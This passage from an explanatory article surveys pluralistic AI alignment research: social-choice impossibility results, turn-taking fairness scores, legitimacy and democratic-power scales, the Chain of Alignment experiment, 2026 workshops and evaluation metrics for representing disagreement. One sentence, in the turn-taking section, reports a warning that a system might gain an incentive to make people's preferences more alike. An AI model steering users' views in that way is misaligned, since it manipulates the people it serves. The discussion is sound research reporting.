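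- If everyone prefers A to B, the method doesn't choose a candidate that ranks B above A when an otherwise identical candidate ranks A above B.
- The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- The method settles on an order for A and B unless the population is split exactly in half.

Arrow also had to rule out a dictator. Qiu's setting does so automatically, because it treats people in the sample as interchangeable.

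This first version assumes that every combination of rankings is available. A stronger theorem covers cases where only some combinations are candidates, which Qiu illustrates with a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for three defendants. One is accused of a $5,000 burglary, another of a $50,000 burglary and the third of fraud. The jury won't punish the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger one, so it can always make its recommendation for the smaller burglary more lenient, but not always more severe. The possible changes run in one direction, so they can't form a cycle. The fraud case has no such restriction, and this alone makes the three conditions incompatible. Qiu shows that the conditions are compatible for some sets of candidates without such cycles, but leaves open whether this is true of all of them.

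A developer therefore has to give up one of the conditions. The Borda count violates the requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. RLHF may already violate it too, because *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the best fit to the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers as a Borda count would. A later version of Qiu's paper describes the sampling results and the first impossibility theorem as mainly conceptual, since they apply techniques well known in other fields. The paper doesn't study strategic voting or how much computation the methods would need.

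### Taking turns

Klassen and colleagues' position paper describes temporal pluralism, in which a group that loses one decision can win the next. Suppose a system makes four decisions for a larger group and a smaller one that always disagree. If it always follows the majority, the smaller group never gets its way. If it alternates between them, each group gets its way twice.

Klassen and colleagues adapt a method for scoring such sequences from their earlier work on fairness. One function records how well each stakeholder has fared so far, a filter selects when to check those records, and another function combines them into a score. For example, the records could count each group's wins, and the score could be the product of the counts. With a single check at the end, majority rule scores 4 × 0 = 0 and taking turns scores 2 × 2 = 4.

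The score also depends on when the balance is checked. With a check after every two decisions, strict alternation scores (1 × 1) × (2 × 2) = 4. If the larger group gets the first two decisions and the smaller group the last two, the score is (2 × 0) × (2 × 2) = 0. Checking after every decision gives every sequence a score of zero, because one group always has nothing after the first decision. The paper's example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes and checks the balance after every ten visits.

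Distributional pluralism would also give each group its share on average. But if a system chose between two equal groups by tossing a coin, four decisions would split evenly only 37.5 per cent of the time, and one group would get nothing 12.5 per cent of the time. A system that takes turns must keep track of whose turn it is, and may have to plan ahead so that the next group's choice is still possible.

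Taking turns is unacceptable when a decision can't be undone. If one group wants to cut down a forest and the other wants to keep it, the group that wants to keep it gains nothing from going second. Nor should a minority's freedom from persecution depend on whose turn it is. Taking turns also works poorly when one group has far more at stake, or when people need a stable rule to plan around, such as a law on what they may publish. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that some periods may matter more than others, and leave open which scoring scheme suits which case. They also warn that people with similar preferences might be easier for a system to satisfy, which could give it an incentive to make people's preferences more alike.

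### Who has the authority to choose the rule?

Someone has to choose between the Borda count, majority rule and taking turns. Kasirzadeh calls this a first-order value choice, along with decisions about what counts as a value, whose values to include and how to measure them. Second-order choices are about who has legitimate authority to make those decisions, and by what process. A developer who lets the public vote on a chatbot's principles, but decides alone who votes and which principles appear on the ballot, has given the public some first-order choices but kept the second-order ones. Kasirzadeh's charge of "pluralistic value-washing" applies if the public's choices are insignificant. A value card would show which choices the developer had kept.

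In *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a talk given two months before the workshop, Kasirzadeh (2024) based the charge on a review of existing projects. Many were not grounded in theories of value pluralism and gave little reason for preferring one approach over another. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem in highly cited alignment papers. So few defined human values that the reviewers had to add a question about it to their checklist.

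The framework classifies the choices but doesn't resolve them. If a company needs legitimate authority to choose a voting rule, it also needs legitimate authority to decide who has that authority, and so on without end. A value card doesn't stop this regress, and a company could fill one in accurately without changing anything. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) moves towards an answer by considering whether the procedure itself is open. It draws on work that ties legitimacy to people having a say, being given reasons and being able to contest decisions, and to audit trails.

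Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, had already distinguished between adding up people's views and asking them to agree on principles through voting and discussion. Democratic procedures can show that people actively endorsed a principle, which adding up their views can't do. Ovadya, Kasirzadeh, the workshop organiser Amy Zhang and others propose a scale for how much power a democratic procedure has. Their position paper appeared at ICML in 2025 under a new title.

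| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: the organisation decides alone |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the organisation interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Writes a full decision, which takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it under criteria fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Starts automatically when agreed conditions arise, and makes a binding decision |
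| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes |

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model. It merged and reworded the results, trained a research model on them and later used one clause for a deployed model. Ovadya and colleagues place this at L1. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which is L4, but its policy advice is only L1. Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, so a high level doesn't make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues add a checklist that includes whether participants are representative and informed and whether the organisation can legally bind itself. They also warn against making a badly run process binding.

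Ovadya and colleagues argue that the public has reason to rely on companies even though governments can regulate, because companies can act faster and know more about their systems, some governments are undemocratic, and AI crosses borders. To explain why companies would surrender power, they argue that sharing it would harm them less than forced break-ups or lost trust, but they give no figures. The scale is perhaps most useful for exposing companies that claim to be more democratic than they are.

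*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the emphasis on making a single AI represent everyone. It favours many sources of authority with different characteristics, partly because the legitimacy of collective choices may matter more for social stability than how well they aggregate preferences.

### Public goals and expert rules

Even in a legitimate public process, people may face questions they can't answer. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who rates chatbot answers to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive but has no medical training, so she may prefer an answer that would do harm. Two raters with the same goal may also disagree because they predict different results. The paper therefore proposes asking the public what a chatbot should achieve and experts how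 to achieve it.

Konya and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of mental health question, ranging from general information to emergencies. About 300 Americans first discussed what good and bad outcomes would look like. GPT-4 turned the statements with broad support into objectives, seven mental health experts refined them, and about 300 people then voted on them. The team kept an objective if more than 75 per cent of voters supported it overall and more than 66 per cent did so in every demographic group it examined. The final sets were supported by 96 to 98 per cent of voters overall and by 92 to 96 per cent in the least supportive groups.

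The experts then helped to write 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question. One rule was that a chatbot should never say a recommendation "will" improve users' symptoms, to avoid giving them a clinically inaccurate picture. A language model graded how well an answer followed each rule, from −1 to 1. The final score was an average that gave more weight to rules the experts thought would serve the objectives.

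The scores for 65 answers had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' ratings of how well the answers met the objectives. The scores ranked a random good answer above a random bad one 96 per cent of the time. Giving every rule equal weight barely changed the correlation (0.83). The experiment shows that written rules can reproduce expert judgement on a small set of answers. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the scores or measure whether users fared better.

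The near-unanimous support is less impressive than it looks, because the process discarded objectives that divided people. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to show compassion and discourage impulsive acts, but people may disagree about whether it should keep urging a distressed user to seek help when the user wants to be left alone. Under this method, experts settle that conflict when they write the rules. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they encoded only the wishes the public shares, and leave conflicting ones to future work. Participants also viewed AI more favourably than the general public, as 29 per cent of them were more excited than concerned about it, compared with 10 per cent in a national survey.

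Kasirzadeh's distinction applies here too. Members of the public chose the objectives, but the researchers selected these participants and the experts. The researchers also set the thresholds for support, which they call "somewhat arbitrary".

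## What followed the workshop?

The organisers scheduled another workshop for 11 July 2026 at ICML in Seoul. ICML lists it as the *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, which implies that the series had no edition in 2025. Wan, Sap, Kang and Amy Zhang returned from the 2024 team. The five new organisers included Taylor Sorensen and Liwei Jiang, who had helped define Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, and JinYeong Bak and Yohan Jo, who work at universities in South Korea.

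### The second workshop

Gordon, an organiser in 2024, became one of four invited speakers, according to the workshop's website. The others were Kasirzadeh, Alice Oh of the South Korean university KAIST, and Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft Research Asia, who has co-written several papers on steering models towards chosen values. The programme allotted 45 minutes to each speaker and 45 to a panel with researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The poster session was an hour and a half, including coffee, up from one hour in 2024.

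The call for papers covered philosophy, machine learning, human-computer interaction, social science, policy, and applications such as public health. Its topics included practical problems for any pluralistic system, such as how to protect users' privacy and what to do when a system represents values that offend some cultural groups. The organisers accepted unfinished work and position papers. All papers were non-archival, so they didn't count as formal publications and could appear elsewhere later. So many people submitted papers that the organisers required at least one author of each to serve as a reviewer. They promised every paper at least three reviewers but left two weeks between the deadline and the decisions, which is little time to check an experiment closely.

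The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) cites two papers from the Seoul workshop. *EGGROLL-IPO*, by Lamerton and colleagues, is about decentralised training with a population's preferences. *Geometry of Values*, by Agarwal and Choudhury, combines "task vectors" to align language models with ethical preferences.

A task vector records what fine-tuning changed in a model. Developers compute it by subtracting the model's parameters before fine-tuning from its parameters afterwards. Adding the whole vector back to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned one, and adding half of it usually gives a weaker version of the same change. With two vectors, τ₁ and τ₂, the combined model has the parameters

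θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

where θ₀ stands for the original parameters and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each change. For example, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a model to put security first and another to put freedom first, then mix the two vectors in different proportions without further training. Conditioned Language Policy has a similar aim, but it trains one adjustable model instead of combining separately trained ones.

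The arithmetic takes little compute, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour will match the coefficients. Two values may change the same parameters in opposite directions, and setting λ₁ to 0.8 doesn't necessarily give security 80 per cent of the influence over an answer.

### Workshops by other groups

In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) name the Vancouver workshop as one of a growing number on alignment, along with two others from 2024 on human feedback and on how models represent information. They argue that the human-computer interaction community had been "notably absent" from such events. That is an odd description of the Vancouver workshop, since three of its nine organisers and one of its keynote speakers, Bernstein, came from that community.

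Shen's group works on "bidirectional" alignment, in which people learn to question and adapt to AI systems while developers adapt the systems to people. Its 2025 workshop at ICLR received more than 100 submissions, and the group planned a second for April 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

PANDORA, a workshop on pluralism in AI and language processing, was part of the EMNLP conference in Budapest in October 2026. Its organisers rejected the assumption that every question has a single correct answer, according to the workshop's *About the Workshop*. They also wanted researchers to separate error from meaningful variation, the problem Zhang and colleagues had studied in chatbot ratings. The workshop's *Call for Papers* included questions about when a decision requires consensus and when a system should abstain, defer to someone else or give several answers. The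 organisers also proposed a checklist for reporting how datasets and evaluations handle disagreement.

Authors at PANDORA could choose formal publication. Nouha Dziri, a co-author of Sorensen's paper on the three kinds of pluralism, co-edited the proceedings. The published papers include *Demographic Pluralism*, which Wu wrote with other colleagues. It prompts a model to answer from the perspectives of different demographic groups and then combines the predictions. The workshop also accepted *Cultural Divergence Preservation* by Chae and colleagues, which measures whether models flatten or exaggerate the differences between countries.

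Differences between countries need their own measure because average error doesn't show whether a model predicts them correctly. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country support a policy and 50 per cent in another. A model that predicts 55 per cent for both removes the difference, while one that predicts 65 and 45 per cent doubles it. Both models are 5 points out for each country, so their average error is the same.

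Another group, Deyi Xiong of Tianjin University and seven colleagues, planned a workshop called PlurVA-LLM for 10 November 2026 at the AACL conference in Zhuhai, China. In their call for papers on the Association for Computational Linguistics website, they argue that most research on value alignment has concerned general safety or a single core value.

PlurVA-LLM included a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same problem. Each team had to build one system that takes a scenario and a country's name and gives the response that best fits the preferences of annotators from that country. The workshop's website, *Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, lists everyday dilemmas from China, Indonesian dilemmas based on Pancasila (the five principles of the country's state philosophy), and Sri Lankan value judgements in English and Sinhala as the sources of scenarios.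 The organisers emphasised balanced performance across the three countries, so a team couldn't do well by fitting only one.

The task tests whether a model can avoid applying one norm everywhere. It is a weaker test of pluralism within a country, because it rewards the single response that best fits national preferences. In Sri Lanka, for example, the task leaves out Tamil, one of the country's two official languages. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm and still overlook substantial disagreement among its people.

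### Which claims of pluralism have evidence behind them

By October 2026 there was enough research for Wu and Bodhwani to classify 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring subjects. To pass their test, a work had to pursue at least one of the three kinds of pluralism and measure success against the judgements of an identified group of people. That group could be a whole population, the people of a country or region, or a subgroup such as women or older people. Only 29 works passed.

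The table shows where those 29 fall. Some appear in more than one cell, so the entries add up to 38.

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The 29 include the study by Ali and colleagues, which trained models on the ratings of particular social groups, and both PANDORA papers. They don't include either of the two papers from the Seoul workshop. PAL and VPL are excluded because they predict what individuals want. Exclusion isn't a judgment of a method's quality, but predicting Ana's choices very well doesn't by itself show how well a system represents disagreement across a country.

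The empty cells are tentative findings. Wu and Bodhwani relied on a single coder, and they say the counts describe only the works they found. They also warn that the empty cell for steerable pluralism depends on their definitions, since a request for "a libertarian view" doesn't refer to any particular population.

The other two empty cells point to a real gap in testing, since none of the 29 works checks whether a model covers the range of views that a particular country or subgroup considers reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Possible answers are to expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current car access. People with limited mobility may disagree with other residents about which answers are defensible, so a test that uses a single list of reasonable answers for the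 whole city could miss a view that matters to them.

Such a test needs two numbers. Coverage is the share of people's reasonable views that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the model's views that people consider reasonable. If residents consider three positions reasonable and a model gives four, including two of those three, its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1/2. Adding more positions might raise coverage, but it would lower validity if residents considered none of them reasonable. The strict definition of Overton pluralism from Sorensen and colleagues requires both to equal 1.

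Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark built by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collecting possible answers and recording which ones each group finds defensible. A model would get no credit for attributing a stereotypical view to a group unless members of that group had supported it.

### Errors that an average can hide

Even a perfect match with a whole population can conceal large errors. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose between options A and B. In one group 80 per cent choose A, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model reverses the groups:

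| | People who choose A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% |
| Both together | 50% | 50% |

They measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions. It is 0, the best possible score, for the combined population and (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 for each group. The example shows only that such an error is possible, not that real models make it. But Sorensen and colleagues couldn't have detected it, because they compared models with the combined answers of all US respondents.

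An average can also hide the fact that a model has missed an opinion. Suppose a group splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model gives no probability to the answer that one person in ten gave. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately whether a model has dropped any answer that people give.

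Steerable models need a different check, because a model can respond strongly to a group's name and still misrepresent the group. Wu and Bodhwani compare the model's distance from the group's real answers before and after steering. If 60 per cent of a group support a policy, and naming the group moves the model's prediction from 40 to 95 per cent, the prediction has moved in the right direction but become less accurate, with its distance growing from 0.2 to 0.35. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest including questions on which groups largely agree, since a model that predicts large differences there is probably relying on stereotypes.

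Testing smaller groups would expose more of these errors, but only if enough people in each group have answered. In a random survey of 1,000 people, an estimate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If researchers divide the same people by age, gender and religion into 50 groups, the average group has 20 members and the margin grows to about 22 points, so a model that looks wrong by 10 points may in fact be accurate. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report group sizes and uncertainty along with the scores. Statistical methods that borrow information from similar groups can make the estimates steadier, but researchers should state how similar they assume the groups are.

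Adding more raters won't capture a view that none of the offered answers expresses. For example, someone who opposes all content moderation can't express that view by choosing between a strict policy and a mild one. RLHF, VPL and PAL all share this weakness because they learn from choices between the answers on offer. Wu and Bodhwani recommend looking for views that are missing from models' usual answers before collecting ratings.

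They also separate describing views accurately from deciding how to use that description. A model that estimates public opinion should represent views in their real proportions, while a tool for public debate may deliberately give neglected arguments more space. Giving every perspective equal weight isn't a neutral compromise, because splitting one perspective into two would double its influence. Alamdari and colleagues' max-quantile rule has a similar weakness when a programmer lists the same action twice.

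Comparing a model's answers with survey responses can't show whether people benefit from using the model. Wu and Bodhwani call for studies of whether users can discover views they hadn't considered, steer a system predictably and correct its mistaken assumptions about them. On this point they cite *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research* (2026), by Elinor Poole-Dayan, Kasirzadeh, Gordon and three others.
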